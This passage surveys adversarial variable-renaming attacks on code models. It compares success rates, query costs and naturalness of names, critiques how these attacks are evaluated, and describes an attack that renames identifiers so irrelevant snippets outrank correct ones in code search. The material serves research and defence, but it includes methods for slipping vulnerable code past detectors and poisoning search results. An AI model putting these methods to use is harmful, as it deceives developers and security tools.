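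The closest evidence comes from Zhang, Ma and colleagues, who tested CodeBERT with two attacks designed for ordinary text, using the same pool of names. One uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far. The other uses locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar candidates to reduce the number of queries.

| Task | RNNS: ASR (%) | RNNS: queries | Particle swarm: ASR (%) | Particle swarm: queries | Hashing: ASR (%) | Hashing: queries |
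|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 69.18 | 588 | 63.63 | 3,945 | 26.62 | 322 |
| Authorship | 73.39 | 1,030 | 52.29 | 4,350 | 19.26 | 459 |
| Java exercises | 75.12 | 816 | 47.30 | 5,076 | 31.58 | 397 |

Particle swarm optimisation succeeded less often than RNNS with over four times as many queries, so the pool alone does not explain RNNS's results. The advantage could come from the seed, the ranking of variables or the rule of keeping the best name.

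### Results on 18 victims

The main experiment covered six tasks in C, Java and Python. Besides defect detection, clone detection and authorship, there were three collections of programs to sort by the exercise they solve: Java250, Python800 and C1000, where the number is the number of exercises. Zhang, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on each task, which gave 18 victims. The exercise classifiers were accurate, at 96% to 98% for Java and Python and 83% to 84% for C. The table gives RNNS's success rate in per cent, with the better of MHM and ALERT in brackets:

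| Task | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 46.50 (39.66) | 41.28 (10.40) | 39.61 (38.79) |
| Defect detection | 69.18 (52.29) | 81.63 (75.19) | 89.45 (86.51) |
| Authorship | 73.39 (64.70) | 80.39 (75.49) | 71.79 (66.97) |
| Java250 | 75.12 (74.03) | 72.30 (46.74) | 63.80 (52.04) |
| Python800 | 77.88 (58.30) | 71.42 (54.15) | 69.07 (52.84) |
| C1000 | 72.96 (59.75) | 72.23 (52.68) | 59.00 (47.86) |

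RNNS had the highest success rate on all 18 victims, with rates from 39.61% to 89.45%. Its lead varied widely. On clone detection, it led by 30.88 points with GraphCodeBERT and by 0.82 with CodeT5. Its 4.9-point lead on authorship with GraphCodeBERT amounts to five programs, because the model had classified only 102 programs correctly.

The results for queries are less one-sided. RNNS averaged between 344 and 1,122 queries per program and needed the fewest on eight victims, against six for MHM and four for ALERT. On C1000 with CodeBERT, for example, MHM used 341 queries and RNNS 538. Zhang, Ma and colleagues conclude that RNNS is more effective and more efficient in all cases, but their results support only the claim about effectiveness. Several hundred queries per program may be too many for an attacker if the victim's owner charges for each one or watches for repeated, nearly identical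 requests. Later attacks have tried other search methods to use fewer queries. ITGen, for instance, uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test.

In its successful attacks, RNNS replaced about 3.6 names per program on average, compared with 5.4 for MHM and 6.0 for ALERT. On defect detection, however, MHM needed fewer replacements than RNNS with two of the three models. The averages cover different sets of programs because each attack succeeded on different ones. In one Java program, RNNS only had to rename `b` to `h`, while ALERT renamed two variables and MHM renamed nearly all of them.

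Removing the limits on distance and length raised RNNS's success rate on every victim model, by 1.74 to 18.35 percentage points. (The paper's text gives the maximum as 8.35, which contradicts its table.) The gains were largest on authorship, where the success rate against CodeBERT rose from 73.39% to 91.74% and the number of queries fell from 1,030 to 448. A likely reason is that names of similar length and meaning preserve part of a programmer's style. Zhang, Ma and colleagues removed both limits together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of similarity.

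The attack is much weaker when it has to produce a particular wrong answer. When CodeBERT had to identify a program's author from among 66 programmers, targeted attacks succeeded in only 6.4% of cases. Zhang, Ma and colleagues attribute this to the number of labels. That can't be a general rule, because DAMP's targeted attacks on code2vec succeeded in 38.5% of cases on average, with about 200,000 possible labels. However, DAMP had access to gradients, and code2vec was unusually fragile.

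### Why a high success rate means less on defect detection

RNNS achieved its two highest success rates on defect detection, where the victim models were only 64% to 67% accurate before any attack. The dataset for this task, Devign, contains about 12,460 vulnerable and 14,858 non-vulnerable functions, according to *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025). Always answering "not vulnerable" would therefore be about 54% accurate, and the victims did only 9 to 13 points better.

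If RNNS attacked every function that CodeT5 classified correctly, the model's accuracy would fall from 67% to about 7%. The attack would therefore be useful to someone trying to get a vulnerable function past a detector. But its success rate is a poor measure of how much ability the model lost, because the model had little ability before the attack.

Much of that ability may have come from word statistics. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), a simple classifier that received only the number of times each word occurred in a function was 63.2% accurate on Devign, about half a percentage point below CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. The experiment doesn't prove that the neural models use the same clues, but if they do, renaming variables changes the evidence behind their correct answers.

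Many of the labels are also wrong. The same paper reports that, in samples from Devign and two similar collections, about half the functions labelled as vulnerable did not contain the vulnerability in question. For all 151 that did, recognising it required information from outside the function, such as the values its callers pass. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) reports that only 24% of the "vulnerable" labels in a sample of 50 from Devign were accurate. If a function labelled as vulnerable is actually sound, a renaming that changes the model's answer from "defective" to "sound" corrects the model but still counts as a successful attack.

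Predictions on this task can also change without a search for harmful names. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022) found that an average of 34.9% of the test examples received different predictions in different runs, with no attack. Wen and colleagues tried a few hundred random strings as variable names in each function and changed 17% of CodeBERT's correct answers, 31% of GraphCodeBERT's and 54% of CodeT5's. A success rate near 90% on CodeT5 is therefore due in large part to how easily the model's predictions change.

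Larger models have not removed the problem. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, October 2026) reported accuracies between 59.6% and 64.3% on Devign for seven fine-tuned models. Four of them were language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and none was more accurate than CodeBERT.

Clone detection is a better test of how much ability a model loses, even though the attacks' success rates are lower. CodeBERT was right about 97% of the time on data with equal numbers of clones and non-clones. At RNNS's success rate of 46.50%, CodeBERT's accuracy would fall to about 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

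## How do the attacks compare, and do the names look natural?

MHM, the random walk through names, came first in one comparison of attacks and last in another. In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) measured average success rates of 57.83% for MHM and 20.32% for ALERT. In the benchmark of Wen and colleagues, MHM averaged 38.00%, the lowest of seven search methods, while the greedy search that ALERT starts with averaged 45.14%. The most likely reason for the reversal is again the choice of names available to the attacks. Du and colleagues let MHM draw names at random, whereas Wen and colleagues gave every method the same short lists of names that fit the context.

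### The search or the supply of names?

Du and colleagues attacked three transformers: CodeBERT, the text generator CodeGPT, and PLBART, which combines an encoder with a decoder. The tasks were clone detection, vulnerability detection in Java, and code summarisation, where the model describes a function in ordinary language. These are averages over the nine victims:

| Attack | Source of new names | ASR (%) | Queries |
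|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random choice | 57.83 | 1,614 |
| WIR-Random | Random choice | 38.77 | 213 |
| ACCENT | Names with similar vectors | 36.40 | 160 |
| ALERT | Predictions from context | 20.32 | 1,946 |
| StyleTransfer | None, changes structure only | 12.12 | 446 |

WIR-Random ranks the variables much as ALERT does, then tries random names for them in that order. It succeeded almost twice as often as ALERT and used about a ninth as many queries.

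Wen and colleagues varied the search and the supply of names separately. Their victims were CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, each fine-tuned on four tasks. Accuracy was 75% to 83% on authorship, 94% to 96% on clone detection, 92% to 97% on sorting Java programs by exercise, and 62% to 64% on defect detection. They tried three supplies of names:

- Random strings of characters.
- Token-based lists, which follow ALERT and keep the 30 names whose vectors are closest to the old name's.
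- Code-based lists, which compare vectors of the whole program and keep the 90 names that change it least.

The table gives the average success rate over the 12 victims, in per cent:

| Search | Random strings | Token-based | Code-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.68 | 45.14 | 50.98 |
| Beam (keeps the two best versions) | 47.09 | 46.10 | 52.32 |
| PWVS (greedy, re-ranks after each change) | 46.17 | 46.13 | 51.81 |
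| RNNS | 45.62 | 45.76 | 51.70 |
| CodeAttack (greedy, with similarity limits) | 23.56 | 46.03 | 50.37 |
| Genetic algorithm | 53.22 | 49.28 | 53.52 |
| MHM | 45.60 | 38.00 | 37.16 |

Greedy search, beam search, PWVS and RNNS differ by at most 1.5 points in any column. Switching from token-based to code-based lists raises all four by about 6 points. However, the code-based lists are three times as long, so the gain may come from having more names to try rather than from a better measure of similarity. The genetic algorithm leads in every column, but with token-based lists it needed about six times as many queries as greedy search for a gain of 4 points.

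The results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. With the genetic algorithm, random strings did better than token-based names on the Java exercises (72.54% against 55.99%) but much worse on clone detection (5.64% against 16.82%). The clone detectors seem fairly robust to meaningless names, so an attack on them needs misleading ones.

Wen and colleagues' proposed attack runs the genetic algorithm and RNNS separately on the code-based lists and combines the successes. Its success rate averaged 61.41%, compared with 47.78% for ALERT. The same two searches reached 56.17% with ALERT's token-based lists, so 8.4 points of the gain come from the search and 5.2 from the lists. The gain was largest on authorship, at 22.57 points, and only 0.39 points on clone detection. Combining two searches can never produce fewer successes than running one of them alone, so part of the improvement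 reflects extra attempts.

### Which names are worth changing?

Du and colleagues also limited MHM to names that occur in a particular place, such as an `if` statement, and let it replace at most one or three of them. The table gives its success rate against CodeBERT in per cent, for programs that contain the kind of statement in question:

| Where the names occur | Clone detection: 1 name | 3 names | Vulnerability detection: 1 name | 3 names | Summarisation: 1 name | 3 names |
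|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method name and parameters | 11.01 | 17.90 | 11.16 | 19.81 | 61.32 | 88.81 |
| `return` | 11.08 | 11.26 | 10.60 | 10.60 | 26.81 | 29.77 |
| `if` | 15.07 | 23.37 | 12.38 | 21.07 | 24.81 | 32.40 |
| `throw` | 10.81 | 13.39 | 7.37 | 7.37 | 25.21 | 27.12 |
| `try` | 13.78 | 23.89 | 8.41 | 15.24 | 22.87 | 30.77 |
| `for` | 16.11 | 26.05 | 10.98 | 18.40 | 26.73 | 35.14 |

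The method's name and parameters matter far more than anything else in summarisation. A good method name is already a short summary, so replacing it deprives both the model and a human reader of their best evidence. The 88.81% is therefore not clearly a fault in the model.

The criterion for success also affects these results. An attack on summarisation succeeds if the BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a summary shares with a reference, falls to zero. The three models averaged only 15 to 19 out of 100 before any attack, so many summaries already had little overlap with their references. A summary can also score zero if it describes a function correctly but in entirely different words.

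In the other two tasks, the location of the changed names matters less than it first seems, because part of the advantage of `for` and `if` may be that they contain more names to change. When MHM could change only one name, the success rates for clone detection ranged from 10.8% to 16.1%. With three names, they ranged from 11.3% to 26.1%, but the rate for `return` hardly rose, presumably because a `return` statement rarely contains several names.

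Du and colleagues used these results to design an attack called BeamAttack. It uses the same kind of names as ALERT, but starts with the most promising statements and keeps several versions of the program at each step. Against CodeBERT on clone detection, it succeeded in 22.43% of cases, compared with 14.48% for ALERT. BeamAttack differs from ALERT in both the order and the search, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the order contributes. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the order of the variables made little difference.

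### Combining renaming with structural changes

CODA, the attack from *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023), finds the victim model's second most likely label for the target program and selects similar programs with that label from the training data. It rewrites the target's structure to look more like theirs, for instance by turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and then renames its variables using names from those programs. The paper tests CODA on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 across five tasks. Against CodeBERT, CODA averaged 73.04%, compared with 38.48% for ALERT and 42.94% for CARROT, which renames identifiers and inserts dead code.

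CODA's success depended on which programs it imitated. When it used randomly chosen training programs instead, its average against CodeBERT fell to 30.83%. This fits the earlier finding from code2vec that an attacker can find many of the most misleading names by counting which names occur with which labels.

Strike, the attack from *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (September 2026), uses a large language model to rewrite small blocks of the program by adding dead code, replacing control structures and reordering independent statements. If the victim model's output is still correct, Strike then renames identifiers. The victims were CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. Strike averaged 35.50% on clone detection, compared with 24.55% for the best competing attack, CODA. On vulnerability detection it averaged 98.54%, and CODA was again the best competitor at 93.32%.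 On summarisation it averaged 73.51%, and the best competitor was ALERT at 48.44%.

Both papers also ran their attacks with one kind of change removed, which allows a direct estimate of what renaming contributes. These are average success rates over all tasks, in per cent:

| Attack and victim | Full attack | Renaming only | Structure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODA, CodeBERT | 73.04 | 62.73 | 35.14 |
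| CODA, GraphCodeBERT | 73.62 | 62.41 | 26.24 |
| CODA, CodeT5 | 70.96 | 50.74 | 38.21 |
| Strike, CodeBERT | 76.95 | 63.04 | 28.89 |
| Strike, CodeGPT | 65.86 | 53.23 | 29.31 |
| Strike, CodeT5 | 64.74 | 48.38 | 37.52 |

Renaming alone achieves between 72% and 86% of the full attack's success rate. Structural changes alone do much less, but adding them to renaming raises the success rate by 10 to 20 points. CODA's renaming alone also beats ALERT by 24 points on CodeBERT, which is further evidence that the supply of names matters.

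*HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) attacks vulnerability detectors with two searches that share their best result. One chooses names using particle swarm optimisation, and the other changes the program's structure. The attack switches searches when one stops making progress. The target models were CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, each trained on three collections of C and C++ functions. HogVul averaged 87.5%, compared with 61.1% for ALERT and 62.2% for DIP, which inserts dead code. Neither ALERT nor DIP combines the two kinds of change, so the gain of about 26 points could come from the combination, the search or both.

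For the two simpler attacks, the importance of names depends on the data. On Devign, ALERT's renaming averaged 79.6% and DIP's dead code 54.1%. DIP scored higher on another collection, DiverseVul, with 67.3% to ALERT's 50.3%.

### What do programmers think of the names?

To test whether ALERT's names look natural, Yang and colleagues showed four programmers 100 short C functions, each beside a renamed version with the changes highlighted. The programmers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the new name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning". ALERT averaged 3.95. MHM averaged far less, though the paper gives its score as 2.18 in the introduction and 1.86 in the results. When MHM chose from ALERT's names, it scored almost as high as ALERT, so the ratings depended on the names available rather than on the search method.

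The three developers in Wen and colleagues' study instead judged whether a program contained unnatural names, which is closer to what a code reviewer does. They flagged 97% to 100% of the programs with random strings, 6% to 10% of those with token-based names and 21% to 35% of those with code-based names. In one function, the three methods renamed the parameter `pic` to `IXSfZ`, `pc` and `pics`. The sample was small, but the results suggest that the higher success rate of code-based lists comes with less natural names.

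Raters disagreed about CODA. In the CODA paper's study, four programmers gave both CODA and ALERT about 4.5 out of 5, and CARROT 2.94. In the Strike study, 12 raters scored CODA lower than ALERT on both fit with the context and similarity to the original. The Strike paper attributes this to code blocks that it says CODA copies from other programs, but the CODA paper describes only rewriting the existing structure and borrowing names. The two studies also used different programs and questions, so they don't establish how natural CODA's output is.

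### What do the automatic measures capture?

Du and colleagues use four automatic measures of quality:

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier change rate | Share of distinct names replaced | How different the new names are |
| Token change rate | Share of all tokens replaced | How different the new names are |
| Edit distance | Characters inserted, deleted or changed | Whether the meaning survives |
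| Cosine similarity | How closely CodeBERT's vectors for the two programs align | Small but misleading changes in a long program |

The first two differ when a variable occurs often. If a function has 100 tokens and five distinct names, renaming one variable that occurs eight times changes 20% of the names but 8% of the tokens.

Edit distance partly reflects name length, which these comparisons do not report separately. Changing `i` to `index` keeps the meaning but takes four edits, while a single edit turns `count` into the unrelated `mount`. The length limit in RNNS has the same weakness. It requires the names to differ in length by less than four characters, so it would reject `index` as a replacement for `i` but, on its own, would accept `mount` for `count`.

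The measures can rank the same attacks differently. Against CodeBERT on clone detection, BeamAttack changed slightly more of the names than ALERT (9.06% against 8.77%) and more of the tokens (1.49% against 1.00%). Yet BeamAttack's programs were closer to the originals by both cosine similarity (0.987 against 0.984) and edit distance (66 characters against 78).

The identifier change rate also appears to be low, and so look good, for attacks that seldom succeed, whatever their names look like. On one dataset, ALERT succeeded in 0.14% of cases and had an identifier change rate of 0.05%. Every successful attack must change at least one name, so a rate that low would require about 2,000 distinct names per function if it covered only successful attacks. The average must therefore include failed attacks as programs with no changes.

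The problem with cosine similarity is that nearly all the scores are close to 1. The average is 0.9701 for attacks on CodeGPT and 0.9716 for attacks on CodeBERT, from which Du and colleagues conclude that attacks on CodeGPT produce less similar programs. The difference is statistically significant, but nothing suggests a programmer would notice it.

The HogVul study measures similarity with CodeBLEU, which compares token sequences, syntax trees and data flow. ALERT scored only 0.29 to 0.53 on CodeBLEU, although its average cosine similarity on vulnerability detection in the Strike study was 0.977. HogVul scored 0.80 to 0.96 even though it changes both names and structure. ALERT's lower scores are hard to explain, since its renaming leaves the syntax tree and data flow intact.

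### Why can't success rates from different papers be ranked?

ALERT's published success rates against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection range from 0.14% to 78.35%:

| Study | Data | CodeBERT's accuracy (%) | ALERT's ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Devign, C | 63.76 | 53.62 |
| HogVul | Devign, C | Not stated | 78.35 |
| HogVul | DiverseVul, C and C++ | Not stated | 44.89 |
| Strike | Juliet, C | 63.76 | 50.49 |
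| Du and colleagues | OWASP, Java | 98.70 | 4.23 |
| Du and colleagues | Juliet, Java | Not stated | 0.14 |

The victim model's accuracy probably explains much of the gap between Devign, where CodeBERT does little better than guessing, and OWASP, a suite of Java test cases for vulnerability detectors. But MHM still fooled the highly accurate OWASP model in 57.12% of cases, so ALERT's 4.23% success rate also reflects its narrow choice of names.

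The Strike paper calls its vulnerability dataset Juliet, but the sizes of its training, validation and test sets and CodeBERT's accuracy exactly match those that Yang and colleagues report for Devign. It is therefore unclear which dataset produced Strike's 98.54%.

The attacks also had different query budgets. Du and colleagues allowed MHM 100 rounds with 30 candidate names in each, while WIR-Random tried at most 30 names per variable. MHM led by 19 points but used more than seven times as many queries, so an attacker who pays for each query might still prefer WIR-Random.

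The studies apply different checks before counting a success. Strike's renamings must pass an analysis of scope and name clashes, and 99.58% did. The paper also reports compiling and running the altered programs where possible, in about 88% of the eligible vulnerability cases. More than 98% of those kept their original runtime result, and excluding the rest lowered the success rate by at most 1.5 points. Without such checks, broken programs can be counted as successes, as may have happened with STRATA in Python.

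## How far does a renaming move a program's representation, and do other models follow?

The success rates compared so far measure whether a prediction changed, but not how far the model's internal vectors moved or whether a name chosen to move one model's vectors also moves another's. Code search is a good task for studying both questions because a search model outputs a vector for the whole program.

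### From a few rows to the whole program

When one single-token name replaces another at m places, m rows of the input matrix each move by e′ − e. Squared lengths add, so the whole matrix shifts by a length of √m |e′ − e|. For nine occurrences and a distance of 2, the length is √(9 × 4) = 6. In the swap function, where three rows each moved by a distance of 1, the length is about 1.73.

If the new name has more tokens than the old one, the two matrices have different numbers of rows, so the formula doesn't apply. In CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, every token after the name also gets a new position embedding. Llama and Qwen, two families of open language models, build the distance between tokens into attention, so a longer name changes only the distances between tokens on opposite sides of it.

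Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TokDrift*, measured how much it matters how names are split by changing only their style, for instance from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`. They gave the programs to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for bug fixing, summarisation and translation. The model's output switched between correct and incorrect in 10.57% of cases where a name split into different pieces after the change, compared with 6.58% where all the names kept the same pieces.

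Attention carries the change to other tokens in two ways. Suppose the token `=` takes 20% of its new vector from one occurrence of `a`, and renaming `a` moves that occurrence's vector by a distance of 1. If the weights stay the same and the layer does nothing else to the vectors, the vector for `=` moves by 0.2. The weight also depends on the name. If `argc` matches `=` better than `a` did, the weight might rise from 20% to 50%, and `=` would then take less from every other token.

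How much renaming changes the final vector depends on the pooling. CodeBERT's classifier uses a marker token whose input row never changes under renaming, so renaming affects that token's final vector only through attention. Mean pooling includes the renamed rows directly but dilutes their effect by averaging them with the other rows, as it did in the swap function.

### How much can the encoder amplify the shift?

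A Lipschitz constant would cap the amplification. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y| for all inputs x and y. If an encoder had a Lipschitz constant of 3, an input shift of 6 could move its output by at most 18.

Standard attention has no such constant that holds for all inputs, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. A toy case shows why. Let each token be a single number, let the score for a pair of tokens be their product, and let softmax turn the scores into weights for averaging the tokens. Take the three tokens t, R and −R. At t = 0, all three weights are 1/3 and the output for the first token is 0. A tiny change in t changes that output by (1 + 2R²)/3 times as much. This factor is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, and it grows without limit as R increases.

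Real embedding tables are finite, so their entries are bounded, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that restricting the inputs to a bounded set therefore loses little in practice. Within a bounded region, one can use a local Lipschitz constant, which *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) defines as the largest norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of all the function's slopes, anywhere in the region. A renaming moves the input in a jump, so the region has to contain the straight line from the old input to the new one. The slope at the original program isn't enough, because the function may be much steeper elsewhere on that line.

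The local constant also depends on the program's length. For one attention layer, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derives a bound that grows with √n, where n is the number of tokens. In BERT and GPT-2, the measured constant grew with about the fourth root of n on ordinary text and with √n on inputs built to be difficult. Going from 100 to 1,600 tokens would thus double the constant for ordinary text and quadruple it in the worst case.

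Bounds of this kind soon become too loose to be useful. If each of 12 layers could double a shift, the bound for the whole encoder would be 2¹² = 4,096, and a shift of 6 could in theory become one of 24,576. Nothing suggests that actual renamings cause shifts anywhere near that large, so the distances have to be measured.

### What do the layers do with a new name?

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, replaced every variable name in a set of short functions with a random string of two to seven characters and kept the functions that still passed their tests. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of all tokens and computed the cosine similarity between the original and the renamed function. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, similarity was highest in layers 8 to 15. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it stayed high across layers 31 to 43. Similarity fell again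 in the upper layers of both models.

An average over all tokens partly hides the change, since most tokens in a program are not variable names. Li and colleagues looked at only the changed names, using the vector of each name's last token in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The similarity between the old and new versions was almost 0 at the input, rose and levelled off in the middle layers, and dropped at the last layer. The middle layers therefore seem to undo part of a renaming. The similarity probably drops at the end because a language model has to output the actual names the program uses.

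However, `sortedLst` and `sorted_lst` mean the same thing, so one would expect a good model to represent them similarly. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, studied misleading changes. They wrote 45 short Python functions and made two variants of each. One had a changed cue, such as "odd" instead of "even" in a function name or comment, and the other had changed code. The old and new wording had the same number of tokens, which kept later positions aligned. Four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then predicted what the code returns. When the cue and the code disagreed, accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points.

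To find out where the change acts, Abdelsalam and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on both versions, copied the vector at one token and one layer from the first run into the second, and measured how far the preferred answer moved towards that of the first run. A score of 0 means no movement, and 1 means a complete switch. The best scores had a consistent order:

| Place of the copied vector | Layer with the strongest effect | Median score |
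|---|---|---|
| The changed token | about 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token before the answer | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The typical run had only one token in between, counting only tokens that scored at least 0.3, and other thresholds gave similar results. In one example, that token was the `0` in the test for whether a number is even. A renaming can alter every later row of the matrix, but the part of the change that decides the answer seems to pass through very few of those rows.

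Neutral names do much less damage to what the model records about a variable. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to read a variable's role, such as adding up values or keeping the largest one so far, from the internal vectors of five language models. Giving the variable a neutral name lowered the classifiers' AUROC, the chance that they rank a variable with the role above one without it, by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to about 88%.

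The position the classifiers read from made a much larger difference. In one test, they had to tell a program from an edited version in which the variable no longer had its role, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. At an early layer, they were right 50% to 59% of the time when reading at the variable and 79% to 92% when reading at the end of the statement. In these models, a token's representation can use only that token and the ones before it, so what happens to a variable in a statement can show up only at later tokens, whose text the renaming doesn't change.

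### How far do whole-program vectors move?

For an embedding model, which turns each program into one vector, the distance is easy to measure. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, had a language model rewrite 100 short programs in each of C++, Java and Python, and kept only rewrites that passed 100 tests. They then measured the cosine distance between the old and new vectors in 14 embedding models. One kind of rewrite changed local names together with spacing, line breaks and comments, so the figures give an idea of what renaming does but don't isolate it. "Heavy" means that more than about two thirds of the code blocks changed:

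| Model | Names and layout, light | Names and layout, heavy | Loops and branches, heavy | Dead code, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-code-3 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.089 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.028 | 0.076 | 0.037 | 0.087 |
| CodeR | 0.033 | 0.122 | 0.073 | 0.221 |
| UniXcoder | 0.066 | 0.288 | 0.167 | 0.453 |

In all four models, a program's representation moved further when names and layout changed than when loops and branches did. It moved by far the most in UniXcoder (2022), the oldest of the four. An example in *GraphCode2Vec* (2021) gives even larger distances for one renamed program, 0.39 in CodeBERT and 0.30 in GraphCodeBERT.

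A small distance doesn't prove that a model understands the code, because some models place all programs close together. Under heavy changes to names and layout, embeddings from OpenAI's Ada-002 moved by 0.048, slightly less than those from Voyage-code-3. But when Sun and colleagues searched for solutions to the same problem in another programming language, one appeared in Ada-002's first ten results 50.4% of the time, compared with 98.5% for Voyage-code-3.

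### Choosing names to match a search query

Unlike these rewrites, which had no target, the attack by Wang and colleagues moves a snippet's vector towards that of a chosen search query. The search engine it attacks computes one vector for the query and one for each snippet, and ranks the snippets by their similarity to the query. The attacker takes an unrelated snippet and renames its identifiers until its similarity to the query is high.

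The attack uses the summed first-order score from the third section, with the similarity to the query in place of the loss. It adds two things:

- A style filter admits only replacements that keep at least as many underscores or capital letters as the original, so `write_fits` can become `load_fast` but not `loadfast`.
- A query-word term rewards tokens that resemble a word in the query. For each candidate, the attack takes the largest inner product between its embedding and that of any query token, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds the result to the score.

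Suppose one candidate has a first-order score of 0.35 and a largest inner product of 0.2 with the query's tokens, and a second has 0.30 and 1.0. The totals are 0.37 and 0.40, so the second candidate ranks higher, although ranking by the gradient alone would put the first ahead.

The attack runs for five rounds and keeps the version most similar to the query, or the original if no version is better. For the query "fastest way to load data", it renamed `write_fits`, a method that writes a file, to `load_fast`, and one of the method's variables to `to_data`. The similarity rose from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+, which supplied the gradients, and from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, which the attack never used.

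### How far did the other models follow?

Wang and colleagues used the 110-million-parameter version of CodeT5+, a successor to CodeT5, as the surrogate. They then tested the renamed snippets on three larger models: OASIS with 1.5 billion parameters, Nomic-embed-code with 7 billion, and Voyage-code-3, a commercial model of undisclosed size. They attacked 10,000 query-snippet pairs from CosQA, a collection of web queries with matching Python functions.

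Similarity rose for 9,899 pairs on CodeT5+ and for almost as many on the other models (9,896 on Voyage-code-3). The counts for the other models are more impressive, because similarity could have fallen on them, whereas on CodeT5+ the attack keeps the original whenever renaming doesn't help.

The average gain was 0.39 on CodeT5+, 0.39 on Nomic-embed-code, 0.27 on Voyage-code-3 and 0.18 on OASIS. These gains are hard to compare directly, because the models use different parts of the similarity scale. The table sets them beside each model's average similarity for irrelevant and correct snippets. The third column is the sum of the average starting value and the average gain, so it is approximate:

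| Model | Irrelevant snippet | The same after the attack | Correct snippet | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 116% |
| Nomic-embed-code | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 99% |
| OASIS | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 85% |
| Voyage-code-3 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 81% |

By this measure, OASIS was about as vulnerable as Voyage-code-3 despite its smaller gain. In all four models, an irrelevant snippet with new names scored almost as high as a correct answer, or higher.

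The vector doesn't need to move far for this. In Voyage-code-3, raising the cosine similarity from 0.38 to 0.65 shrinks the angle between the query and the snippet from 67.7° to 49.5°. The snippet's vector has to turn by at least 18.2°, which is a cosine distance of 0.05. In Sun and colleagues' tests, heavy changes to names and layout moved the same model's vectors by 0.051 on average. Wang and colleagues don't report how far the vectors moved, but it was probably further than the minimum, since a vector seldom moves straight towards the query. Still, the comparison suggests that the direction of the move matters more than its size.

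Names chosen with CodeT5+ raised OASIS's similarity scores by 0.18, more than the 0.14 from names chosen with OASIS's own gradients. Wang and colleagues also adapted two older attacks to code search and ran each on 1,000 pairs. DAMP, with full access to OASIS, raised scores by 0.10, compared with 0.19 for the names from CodeT5+. CodeAttack, which searches by querying the model it attacks, raised scores on Voyage-code-3 by 0.05 using 10.8 million queries. The names from CodeT5+ raised them by 0.28, with one query per pair used only to measure the result.

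An attacker can also estimate in advance which snippets the attack will work on, because gains on the surrogate correlate with gains on Voyage-code-3. The correlation was 0.64 with CodeT5+ as the surrogate and 0.88 with OASIS, perhaps because OASIS and Voyage-code-3 use the same tokeniser. But the attack can transfer without a shared tokeniser. CodeT5+ has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, compared with about 152,000 for the others, and its names still produced the larger gains.

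The attacker doesn't need to know the exact query either. When Wang and colleagues reworded the queries after the attack, the gain on Voyage-code-3 fell only from 0.27 to 0.25. They conclude that the attack targets the intent behind a query rather than its wording. But about 59% of the tokens in the reworded queries also occurred in the originals, so shared words could account for much of the remaining gain.

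### What happens to the search results?

Wang and colleagues score the results by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the correct snippet's position, on a scale of 100. For each query in CosQA, they altered 10% of the irrelevant snippets, about 50 out of 500:

| Model | MRR before | MRR after |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 74.08 | 1.79 |
| OASIS | 80.57 | 5.99 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 83.03 | 5.95 |
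| Voyage-code-3 | 87.06 | 9.52 |

With only five altered snippets per query, the MRR of Voyage-code-3 still fell by 44 points, to about 43.

This test is very favourable to the attacker, because every query has its own copy of the collection, with about 50 snippets altered for that query alone. Over 500 queries, that makes some 25,000 altered snippets. A real search engine has one collection for everybody. Wang and colleagues therefore also built a shared collection of 500 snippets for 20 queries and added one altered snippet per query. The MRR fell by 38.2 points on CodeT5+, 14.4 on Nomic-embed-code and 11.9 on OASIS. (They give no figure for Voyage-code-3.)

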